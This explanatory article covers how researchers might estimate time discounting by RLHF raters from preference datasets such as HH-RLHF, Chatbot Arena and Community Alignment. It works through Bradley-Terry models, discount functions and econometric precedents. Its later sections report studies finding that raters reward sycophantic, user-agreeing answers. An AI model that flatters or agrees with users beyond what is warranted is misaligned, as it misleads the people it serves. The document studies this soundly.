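# Estimating time discounting from existing AI preference datasets by coding delayed costs after the fact

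## What preference datasets record and what discounting means

A preference dataset is a collection of choices that people made between answers from AI language models. Developers use these datasets to train assistants, because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good. Each record, or comparison, contains a prompt, two answers and the choice that one person, the rater, made between them. It does not include any later costs of the chosen answer. A researcher might try to add information about those costs afterwards, then use the choices to estimate how heavily the raters discounted them, that is, how much less weight they gave a cost because it lay in the future.

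In an invented case, a rater asks for a script that imports customer records from a spreadsheet into a database. One answer is short and works at once, but it stores the database password in the code. The other keeps the password elsewhere but takes 15 minutes to set up. The rater picks the quick script. Eight months later, a colleague shares the file outside the firm, a stranger reads the password, and the firm pays for the clean-up. That bill is a delayed cost, and the eight months are its delay. We call a comparison a trade-off pair when one answer is better now and the other has the smaller delayed cost. This case belongs to a dataset of 50,000 comparisons, also invented, which serves as the worked example from here on.

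### From choices to a reward model

Developers usually use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, higher for answers that raters tend to prefer. They then train the assistant by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with that score as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail for assistants at the AI company Anthropic.

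The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If answer A has score s(A) and answer B has score s(B), then

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the two scores. If the quick script has an invented score of 1.2 and the careful script has 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the probability that a rater picks the quick script is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Adding five points to both scores leaves this probability the same, because it depends only on the difference.

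Training reverses this calculation and infers scores from choices. At a gap of 0.8, each vote for the quick script widens the gap in proportion to 0.31 (one minus the predicted 69%), and each vote for the careful script narrows it in proportion to 0.69. These changes cancel when 69 of every 100 votes go to the quick script, so the scores settle where the predicted share matches the real one. On held-out data, Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness choices predicted vote shares very well. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to rank whole language models, fitting one score per model to votes on many different prompts.

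Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes reward modelling as, at best, a compression of many dimensions into one. For the script, the reward model learns a gap of 0.8 whether the 69 raters never saw the password, saw it and expected no trouble, or expected trouble but thought eight months was a long way off. More votes do not solve this problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common assumption that each prompt has a stable preference probability and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. Such noise averages out over 50,000 comparisons, but shortsightedness that most raters share does not.

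### What three public datasets contain

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") comes mostly from US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, with others from Upwork. They chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and picked one. For the helpfulness part, Bai and colleagues asked them to choose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness part, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response, so anyone who reuses those records has to check whether the recorded choice marks the more or the less harmful response. The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred one response, but Bai and colleagues left out the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. The public data contain the conversations, the paired responses and the choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic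 Monoculture*, count 169,352 comparisons by 115 people (Chiang and colleagues put the number of people at 143), with no written reasons and no way to tell which person made which choice. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), who audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, also criticise it for not labelling the severity of the harms. Bai and colleagues did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and report that they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A broken link is an example of a delayed cost, because it affects the user only when they click on it.

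On Chatbot Arena, a public website, volunteers type any prompt they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues set no grading rubric because they thought it would be hard to get so many people to apply the same one. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes. The public releases contain different fields. The first, from LMSYS, which then ran the site, has 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, with the model names, the full text, the vote and an anonymised user ID. A later release by LMArena (2025), which ran the site by then, has 140,000 votes from April to July 2025. Its key fields include the result, the conversations, a session ID, the vote's position within the session, topic tags and a marker for conversations that involve code,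 which would help a researcher find requests like the one for the import script. The list of key fields has no user ID, so researchers would have to group votes by session rather than by person.

Community Alignment, published by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose one of four answers, so each choice yields three pairs of chosen and rejected answers that all rest on a single judgement. They were asked to go by their own opinion, ignore what the company might value, and talk about something important to them, such as work, religion or family. Unlike HH-RLHF, this dataset separates the choices by annotator, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators also wrote reasons for 44% of the comparisons. These could be valuable here because an annotator who mentions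 a drawback of an answer has noticed it.

The three groups of raters had different stakes in the answers. A volunteer who wants a script may run it and live with the result, whereas a crowdworker with a quota of conversations probably won't. None of the three datasets records what happened after the conversation. A later coder, human or language model, would have to judge from the text how severe an answer's delayed cost is, when it arrives and how visible it was to the rater. The coder could not recover some facts about the raters from the text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* lists time on task, breaks, workload and the content a rater had just seen.

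### Three shapes of discounting

A discount function D(t) gives the weight of a cost at delay t relative to an equal cost that falls immediately, so D(0) is 1. If D at eight months is 0.6, a clean-up bill of 1,000 dollars due in eight months counts in the choice as much as a bill of 600 dollars today. Three forms of D(t) are the most common in the literature.

Exponential discounting reduces value by the same proportion in every period, so D(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting falls steeply at first and then flattens, following D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. Present-biased (or quasi-hyperbolic) discounting adds a one-off drop for everything that is not immediate, so D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^t for every later period, with β below 1 for a present-biased person. The table measures t in months, and its parameters are invented so that the three curves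 nearly meet at one year.

| Delay | Exponential (δ = 0.95) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.07) | Present-biased (β = 0.7, δ = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 month | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 1 year | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

If every delayed cost in a dataset fell about a year after the choice, we could not tell these curves apart, however much data we had. They differ in the first month and many years out, so a dataset needs costs at both short and long delays to show the differences.

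The shape of the discount function matters because a present-biased person changes their mind as time passes. Collins's *Time preference* gives an example with weekly periods and both β and δ at 0.95. Offered 100 dollars today or 110 next week, this person takes the 100, since the 110 is worth only 99.28 to them today. If both payments are moved a week later, they prefer to wait for the 110, which is worth 94.31 to them today, against 90.25 for the 100. An exponential discounter with the same δ waits both times.

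The import script can produce the same reversal. Suppose the trouble the password will cause is 1.4 times as bad as fifteen minutes of set-up, and the rater has the present-biased weights in the table. Today the trouble, eight months off, counts for 0.83 and the set-up for 1, so the rater picks the quick script. If the rater had been asked a month earlier, the trouble would have counted for 0.82 and the set-up for 0.69, and the rater would have picked the careful script. A preference dataset records only the choice made on the day, so any evidence of present bias has to come from comparing many pairs whose costs arrive at different delays.

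Reinforcement learning has its own discount factor, which can be confused with time discounting by raters. Lambert explains that this factor is a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ, that the training algorithm uses to shrink future rewards. It does not measure how raters weigh harm that comes after the conversation.

### Why anyone wants the estimate

Critics of current training methods already assume that raters neglect the future. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that training relies on ratings and pairwise choices people make in the moment, and can serve those people well only if what they like in the moment is a good guide to what benefits them later. They argue that human preferences often favour immediate satisfaction, so training on them risks rewarding answers that please now and do damage over time. They gather evidence of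 harm to thinking skills, relationships, emotional life and sense of agency. One study in their survey followed cancer specialists for a year and found early productivity gains alongside a gradual loss of expertise. Denton and colleagues grant that training on preferences is not the only cause, and that researchers struggle to trace long-run outcomes to particular model behaviours.

This evidence bears on whether later harm happens. Denton and colleagues' paper is a literature synthesis and does not measure whether raters gave that harm too little weight when they voted. A rater might care about next year as much as about today and still vote for a harmful answer because nothing on the screen hinted at the harm. Much of the harm the paper describes also builds up over months of use, and no single answer causes it. The stored password is an easier case because one answer causes all the harm.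 A discount estimated from comparisons would therefore test the critique for harms caused by single answers, but would do little to test it for harms that build up over time.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, make a similar complaint about labels from single sessions. They want providers to offer an opt-in mode that aims for longer-term outcomes such as less regret. They also say that preference training works well where people can judge success immediately, and give working code as an example. The import script suggests that this is too optimistic, because the rater can see that the script works, but it still causes problems eight months later.

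Others have begun to correct for the supposed neglect. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) starts from the concern that annotators reason myopically, and weights each label by how rational the annotator probably was when making it. A measured discount function would allow a narrower correction, for delay alone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about the votes in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, where they argue that people often answer on the spot without a settled view. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If many votes are made this way, a discount fitted to them describes how people click and may reveal little about what they value.

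As of December 2026, a search of recent papers had found no published study that codes the delay of costs in a preference dataset and reports a discount. The search was limited, so such a study may exist. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the closest figures, but they are discount rates for language models themselves, not estimates from a preference dataset. They come from a standard 27-item questionnaire that offers a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. Two small Qwen models had rates of k = 0.0025 and 0.0016, against a benchmark of 0.013 for people. If delay is measured in days, as is usual for this questionnaire, a cost eight months away has a weight of about 0.24 at the human rate, and 0.63 and 0.72 at the models' rates. These rates are based on explicit offers of money with stated dates, whereas the rater who chose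 the quick script saw neither a price nor a date.

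## What has to be coded before a discount can be calculated

Votes alone are not enough to separate a discount from a rater's other reasons for choosing an answer. A researcher therefore has to code the size and timing of each answer's costs, then fit a model that lets the weight of a cost vary with its delay.

### Splitting the score into parts

To measure discounting, the researcher writes an answer's Bradley-Terry score as a sum. With just two delays, none and 30 days, the score of answer A is

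s(A) = q(A) − b₀C₀(A) − b₃₀C₃₀(A)

Here q(A) stands for everything the rater gets from the answer today, such as a clear explanation or code that runs. C₀(A) is the severity of any cost that falls at once, and C₃₀(A) is the severity of any cost that arrives after 30 days. The coefficients b₀ and b₃₀ measure how strongly one unit of cost at each delay counts against the answer. Each further delay needs one more term. The log-odds of choosing A over B are still the difference between the two scores:

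log-odds = [q(A) − q(B)] − b₀[C₀(A) − C₀(B)] − b₃₀[C₃₀(A) − C₃₀(B)]

A rater who discounts treats a cost of severity C at delay t like an immediate cost of severity D(t) × C. The coefficient on costs at delay t is therefore b₀ × D(t), and dividing it by b₀ leaves the discount function:

D(t) = bₜ / b₀

Suppose coders have labelled the 50,000 invented comparisons, and the fitted coefficients are 0.80 for immediate costs and 0.48 for costs delayed by 30 days. Then D at 30 days is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60.

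In another invented pair from the same dataset, a rater wants a script that emails a weekly sales report. One answer uses a trial key for the email service, which expires after 30 days and will then take an hour to fix. The other asks the rater to register for a permanent key, which takes half an hour today. If half an hour of lost work counts as one unit of severity and the answers are otherwise equally good, the log-odds of choosing the trial key are 0.80 × 1 − 0.48 × 2 = −0.16, and 46% of raters choose it. Without discounting, the later hour would count at the full 0.80 per unit, and the share would be 31%. A pair whose answers have the same costs at the same delays adds nothing to the estimate of b₀ or b₃₀, because the differences in cost are zero.

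The coder has to label the rejected answer as carefully as the chosen one, because the model uses the differences between them. Train and Croissant (2025) make this point in *Exercise 1*, a worked example for students of choice models, with data on heating systems in 900 new Californian houses. Besides the cost of the installed system, the researcher has to work out what each of the other four systems would have cost to install and run in the same house.

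The example also shows how much the estimated discount rate depends on q. When the model includes only installation cost and yearly running cost, the choices imply that people would pay 73 cents once to save a dollar every year, which means a discount rate of 136% a year. Adding a constant for each type of system, to account for whatever else makes people prefer it, raises that payment to 4.56 dollars and lowers the rate to 22%. A preference dataset has no small set of recurring options that could each have a constant, so measures of the answer's immediate quality have to account for those other reasons.

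In the heating data, the builder made the choice, but the buyers paid the running costs. Train and Croissant note that a builder would apply a higher discount rate than the buyers if the buyers were badly informed about the savings or did not believe in them. A crowdworker who rates a script but never runs it is in a similar position, and the ratio b₃₀/b₀ then describes how the crowdworker weighs somebody else's costs.

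### Why only the ratio can be recovered

The coefficients 0.80 and 0.48 mean little on their own, because their size depends on how erratic the choices are. If another group of raters weighed costs the same way but random influences on their choices were twice as large, both coefficients would halve, to 0.40 and 0.24, and the ratio would still be 0.60. A smaller b₃₀ in one dataset than in another is therefore not evidence that its raters were less patient. The random influences cancel out of the ratio only if they are equally large at every delay. If raters guess more often on pairs with delayed costs because those pairs are harder to judge, b₃₀ shrinks by more than b₀ and the raters look more impatient than they are.

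Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does, faces a broader form of this problem because several sets of preferences can produce the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis of this ambiguity to agents that discount hyperbolically. Coding the costs narrows the possibilities by fixing the size of the harm independently of the choices, so that only its weight has to be inferred from them.

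This works only if a given severity score means the same thing at every delay. If a coder doubles every severity score, both coefficients halve and D doesn't change. But if the coder doubles only the scores for delayed costs, b₃₀ falls to 0.24 and D falls from 0.60 to 0.30, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

Coders are more likely to make the opposite mistake and score a delayed harm too low. They are people, or models trained on what people write, so a harm a month away may seem milder to them than the same harm today. A coder who gives a delayed harm a 3, when it would get a 5 on the day it arrived, has already applied a discount of 0.60. The low scores raise the fitted b₃₀ to 0.80, and D comes out at 1.00, as if the raters did not discount at all. Coders should therefore rate a cost as it will be when it arrives and record the delay separately.

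Estimating the discount also requires coding immediate costs. If coders labelled only delayed costs, the researcher would have b₃₀ = 0.48 but no b₀ to divide it by. That figure fits equally well with a b₀ of 0.80 and a D of 0.60, a b₀ of 1.60 and a D of 0.30, or a b₀ of 0.48 and no discounting. Adding costs at 180 days would show how much the weight drops between day 30 and day 180, but not how much it drops before day 30. In the present-biased form, where D(t) = βδ^t, the factor β multiplies both delayed coefficients and cancels when one is divided by the other. The researcher therefore could not detect present bias, which is the kind of shortsightedness that critics of preference training have most in mind.

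The immediate costs also have to be comparable with the delayed ones. For example, a script that wipes 200 customer records on its first run can be compared with one that corrupts 200 records a month later. An irritating tone is hard to compare with a password leaked later, because the coder has no obvious way to put the two on one scale.

Since b₀ is the denominator, uncertainty about it affects every point on the discount curve. If both invented coefficients had a standard error of 0.05 and the errors were independent, the 95% interval for D at 30 days would run from about 0.46 to 0.74. That range includes fairly patient raters and raters who ignore more than half of a cost a month away. The interval doesn't include the further error from random mistakes in the coded costs.

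### From one weight to a curve

Exponential and hyperbolic discounting can both fit a measured weight of 0.60 at 30 days exactly, so this one measurement does not determine the weight at other delays. The exponential form, D(t) = exp(−rt), fits when r is −ln(0.60)/30, or 0.017 a day. The hyperbolic form, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), fits when k is (1/0.60 − 1)/30, or 0.022 a day.

The exponential and hyperbolic curves diverge soon after the measured point. At one year the exponential curve gives a weight of about 0.002 and the hyperbolic curve about 0.11, more than 50 times as much. In the stored-password example, a 1,000-dollar clean-up bill arrives after eight months. The rater would treat that bill like 17 dollars today under the exponential curve and like 158 dollars under the hyperbolic curve. A present-biased model with β = 0.60 and no further discounting also fits the measured point, and under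 it the rater would treat the bill like 600 dollars. To choose between the three models, the researcher needs costs at several delays and a separate coefficient for each delay.

In *Estimating discount rates for environmental quality from utility-based choice experiments*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2008) fitted a model of this kind to survey answers. They asked each of 2,914 Americans to choose five times among three policies for cleaning up lakes and rivers. The policies differed in yearly cost, in the size of the improvement, and in whether it began now or in two, four or six years. The model was a logit, the same family as Bradley-Terry, and it let the value of an improvement differ at each delay. One percentage point of improvement added 0.1483 to a policy's score if it began immediately, 0.1135 if it began after two years, 0.1073 after four and 0.0900 after six.

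Dividing each by 0.1483 gives weights of 0.77, 0.72 and 0.61, with most of the fall in the first two years. An exponential curve drawn through the two-year weight alone would have predicted 0.45 at six years, and a simple hyperbolic curve 0.52. Both would have made these respondents look more impatient about the distant future than they were.

Each improvement in the study lasted five years, so even the "immediate" one lay mostly in the future. Once Viscusi and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated β at between 0.48 and 0.61, a much sharper initial drop than the weight of 0.77 suggests. A coder faces the same problem when an answer's cost starts today and continues for a year, and should not code all of that cost as immediate.

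The model also had a separate delay term, which took 0.1337 off a policy's score for each year of waiting, however large the improvement. Viscusi and colleagues suggest that people may dislike delay for reasons other than discounting, such as the chance that a delayed policy will never happen. If the penalty were counted as discounting, a ten-point improvement two years away would have a weight of about 0.59 instead of 0.77. Researchers who code old comparisons will also have to decide whether to count such a penalty as discounting, and should report D both ways if the choice changes it much.

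### A discount rate from air conditioners

Viscusi and colleagues wrote the amounts and dates into their questions. The closest precedent for inferring a discount rate from choices that no researcher designed is Hausman (1979). *Individual discount rates and the purchase and utilization of energy-using durables* looked for the discount rate that would explain the purchases of 65 American households that had bought a room air conditioner in 1975 or 1976. A cheap, inefficient air conditioner resembles the quick script because it saves money today and costs more later.

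He knew which air conditioner each household had bought, but not what the household expected to pay for electricity or what the models it turned down would have cost. To estimate the missing prices, he fitted a regression to 409 air conditioners on the market and predicted what each household would have paid in the two efficiency classes it did not choose. To estimate running costs, he used 46 air conditioners with their own electricity meters to estimate how use depended on climate, capacity, efficiency and the price of power, and applied the result to all three efficiency classes. He then fitted a statistical model of the choice between low, medium and high efficiency.

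The coefficient on purchase price was −0.045 and the coefficient on yearly running cost was −0.194. As in the invented dataset, only their ratio has a meaning, which Hausman points out himself. It is about 0.23, so an extra dollar in the shop put buyers off as much as an extra 23 cents on the electricity bill every year. To turn this into a discount rate he had to know for how many years the 23 cents would go on. No official figure existed, so he compared the ages of 1,101 surviving machines with past sales and estimated a mean life of 9.94 years and a median of 8.49. If r is the yearly discount rate and L the lifetime in years, the rate is the value of r that solves

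0.23 = r / [(1 + r)(1 − (1 + r)^(−L))]

The mean lifetime gives a discount rate of 26.4% a year. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumed lifetime. The rows for five years and for a machine that never wears out apply Hausman's formula to lifetimes he did not use.

| Assumed lifetime | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|
| 5 years | about 8% |
| 8.49 years (median) | 24.1% |
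| 9.94 years (mean) | 26.4% |
| Never wears out | about 30% |
| Efficient models last longer than others | 14.8% |

The last row comes from a second version of the model, in which Hausman let durability differ between efficiency classes. His headline figure of about 20% lies between that result and the first. He also assumed that a worn-out machine had no scrap value, that electricity prices would not rise faster than air conditioner prices, and that buyers expected the average weather of five recent years. He thought changing the price assumption would make little difference. The assumed lifetime clearly matters. If buyers expected their machines to last five years, they were far more patient than Hausman concluded. A coder would have to estimate the corresponding delay for each AI answer.

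The estimate is also imprecise, because the running-cost coefficient has a standard error of 0.110, more than half the size of the coefficient itself. Moving the coefficient up or down by one standard error, with everything else fixed, gives discount rates from about 10% to about 115% a year. The invented dataset has many more choices than Hausman's 65, which would reduce this kind of error but would not correct a wrong assumption about delay.

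In the years Hausman studied, almost every air conditioner on sale had a tag showing its efficiency and the range of efficiencies available for its size, so buyers could in principle work out the running costs. A coder of AI answers has no such tag to rely on, since nothing on the quick script warns raters about the password. If a rater never notices a cost, its coefficient is close to zero, just as it would be if the rater noticed the cost and discounted it heavily.

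He also found that the rate fell as income rose, from 39% for households in the $10,000 income class to 8.9% in the $35,000 class, although each class had only a handful of buyers. A single D for all the raters in a preference dataset could hide differences this large.

Gately (1980), in a comment on Hausman's article with the same title, similarly calculated rates from 45% to 300% for refrigerators. According to Whittier's later paper on appliance purchases, the top figure came from shops that sold standard refrigerators beside efficient ones that cost only slightly more. Gately inferred the rate from the standard models being on sale, assuming that people bought them. A rate of 300% would mean that a dollar saved next year was worth 25 cents today. It is more plausible that many buyers did not compare running costs, or that the shop had only the standard model in stock. Economists have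 since had similar arguments about car buyers and fuel costs. If AI answers yield a very high estimated discount, researchers should recheck the coding before drawing conclusions about the raters.

### When the experimenter sets the amounts and dates

Psychologists avoid most of these assumptions by writing the choices themselves. The discount rates for language models mentioned earlier come from the 27-item Kirby questionnaire, named after the psychologist Kris Kirby. One item offers 54 dollars today or 55 dollars in 117 days. Setting 54 equal to 55/(1 + 117k) gives k = 0.00016 a day, so anyone who takes the 54 dollars has a k above this and anyone who waits has a k below it. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition*, a study of patients after anaesthesia, used nine of the items. It lists the item at the opposite extreme as 11 dollars today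 or 30 dollars in a week, where the balance point is about 0.25 a day. The other items lie between these two, and a person's k is roughly where their answers switch between taking the money today and waiting.

The design also separates variables that could otherwise be correlated. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, in which college students took the questionnaire, reports delays of 7 to 186 days and delayed rewards of $25 to $85. According to *Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches to Identify Behavioral Markers for Substance Use Disorders*, the order of the items is unrelated to the amounts, the delays or the discount rate at which the two rewards are equally valuable. Researchers can also score the small, medium and large sums separately before combining them, as *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations*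 did with adolescents. The separate scores show whether people discount large sums differently from small ones, whereas the simple ratio b₃₀/b₀ assumes they do not.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and between half and 30 times that sum after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they found the multiple at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. The discount factor D(t) is one divided by that multiple. Severity does not need to be coded because both options are in dollars. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, a hyperbolic curve fitted the results closely and an exponential curve fitted them badly.

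Mazeika and colleagues excluded models with inconsistent answers from their main analysis, and such models may be common. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra money for waiting, and found that for most of the models tested, the share of patient choices did not change with them in the orderly way discounting predicts. A designed task therefore does not guarantee a usable discount function, but it can reveal a bad one. For example, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gave Qwen3-4B the standard questionnaire, then raised or lowered the later sum in each item until the model's answer flipped. The median k from these flips was 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire figure.

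Researchers cannot ask the rater who chose the quick script whether they would still choose it if the password leaked after two months, or if the clean-up cost twice as much. And no experimenter set the amounts and dates so that mild and severe harms would appear equally often at every delay.

An uneven mix of costs can make raters appear to discount when they do not. Suppose the immediate costs in a dataset are all small annoyances of severity 1, the delayed costs are all serious failures of severity 4, and raters do not discount but regard a failure as only twice as bad as an annoyance. If an annoyance takes 0.80 off an answer's score, a delayed failure takes off 1.60, which is 0.40 per unit of severity. The model's estimate is then D = 0.50, even though the raters care about next month exactly as much as about today. The researcher could detect the mistake only if the dataset also included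 some severe immediate costs or some mild delayed ones.

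## What earlier studies found by coding old preference data

HH-RLHF has no column for flattery or later costs, but researchers have measured how much its raters reward flattery. A coder labels both answers in each old comparison for a trait such as flattery, and the researcher checks whether the labels predict the raters' votes. The best-studied trait is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than it should.

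### Twenty-three qualities in 15,000 pairs

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, empathy, and agreement with the user's beliefs. GPT-4 could also reply that the two were equal. Its prompt contained the conversation and both answers, but not the rater's choice.

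Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing A = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a quality, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that quality, estimated from the votes. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score split into parts, as in the discount equation, but the parts here are qualities of the text rather than costs at different delays.

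Using only 23 crude labels, the regression predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time on 1,000 pairs it had not been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset and using the full text, was right about 72% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This is encouraging for coding old data, but the regression's weights could still be wrong. If two qualities usually occur together, the regression can shift weight from one to the other and predict the choices just as well.

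No single quality changed a response's chance of winning a vote by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, a change of 0.24 in the log-odds. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthful responses were also more likely to win.

Sharma and colleagues tested how stable these weights were by refitting the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. They also removed qualities from the regression to see how the other weights moved, which imitates the effect of an omitted variable. Agreement stayed near the top throughout, but in some runs an authoritative tone predicted the votes better. Two questions measured agreement, one about beliefs the user stated and one about beliefs the user implied. The regression could not reliably separate their weights, so the published result combines them.

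The labels got less scrutiny. Sharma and colleagues checked some by hand but give no error rate, and they argue that errors matter little in a dataset this large. But random errors in a label shrink its weight towards zero, and adding more pairs makes the weight more precise without correcting that bias.

A bigger problem is that the question about agreement did not cover whether the user was right. Agreeing with a user who says the Earth orbits the Sun gets the same label as agreeing with one who says the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The regression has a separate weight for truthfulness, but it only adds the two weights together, so it cannot show whether raters like agreement less when the user is wrong.

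Work on personal advice has a similar gap. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy more broadly, as too much care for the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, uses GPT-4o to label whether answers to requests for advice show behaviours such as emotional validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing. Applying the benchmark to preference datasets showed that they reward sycophantic answers. The final version of the study, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reports the same result but cautions that validation may comfort one person and mislead another; the labels alone do not distinguish these cases.

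Automated feature discovery doesn't need a fixed list of qualities. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena. Clarity came up in 48% of the explanations, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. When 50 people looked at a sample of the pairs, they picked GPT-4o's explanation as a likely reason more than 70% of the time. But GPT-4o was shown which answer had won, which someone coding delayed costs should not see. A coder who knows that the rater picked a quick script that stores a password may look for reasons to play down the risk, and the estimated discount would then partly reflect the coder's bias.

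### Whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, filled the gap that Sharma and colleagues had left. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. They split the 10,964 examples from Community Alignment into 32,891 pairwise comparisons.

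Their coder is a language model they call a grader. It first classifies each of the user's claims, without regard to how the assistant replied, as one of the following: valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported ("turmeric cures arthritis"), contested ("remote work is more productive"), a matter of faith or values, or impossible to verify. It then rates the reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Fixed rules combine the two judgements and flag a reply as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

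Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the grader against human labels twice. Three authors labelled 299 replies, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275 (91.97%). In the other 24, the grader flagged a reply that the majority had accepted. Five experts labelled another 99 replies, and the grader matched their verdict on 92 (92.9%). In both checks the labellers discussed their disagreements before settling on the labels, so these figures probably overstate how well the grader would match one person working alone.

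The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Agreed more | Equal | Agreed less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

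In all three datasets, raters leaned towards responses that agreed with the user, though barely in Community Alignment, and ties were the most common result in each. The results were less uniform when the pairs were split by the user's claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
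| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user's claim had some merit. On moral and interpersonal questions, the gap falls from 14.7 points when the claim is contested to 3.4 when it is invalid. In Community Alignment, it turns slightly negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like agreement. The earlier finding that raters reward answers matching the user's beliefs still stands.

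Chatbot Arena does not fit this conclusion well, because its largest gap in the table is for invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because they put raters in different roles. Arena voters pick the response they personally prefer, whereas HH-RLHF crowdworkers only play the part of a user.

The smaller gaps for inappropriate agreement are weaker evidence for the narrower conclusion than they seem. The gaps are +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment, but in 80% to 87% of pairs both answers got the same flag, and those pairs don't show what raters prefer. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF raters chose the answer flagged for inappropriate agreement 58% of the time, about as often as they chose the one flagged for agreement in general (59%). The two figures are 55% and 59% in Chatbot Arena, and 50% and 52% in Community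 Alignment.

The small gap matters to a developer about to train on the data because it shows how rarely raters reward unwarranted agreement, but the share among pairs that differ is more useful to a researcher studying the raters. Similarly, pairs that involve a trade-off with delayed costs may be rare in the 50,000 invented comparisons, but that would not mean the raters are more patient.

The grader also flagged answers that wrongly challenged a sound claim. In the Arena pairs where only one answer did this, voters chose the other answer 74% of the time. Some of the voters' apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a dislike of being wrongly corrected.

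Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with two other language models. On the 14,201 pairs that all three models graded, any two gave the same verdict about which answer agreed more, or whether the answers tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. Every grader still found a positive gap in every dataset, but the size of the gap varied, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF. That variation is acceptable in a study of sycophancy, where the main question is whether the gap is positive. A researcher estimating a discount also needs the sizes of the weights, because a discount is a ratio of two weights.

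### Votes do not explain everything a model does

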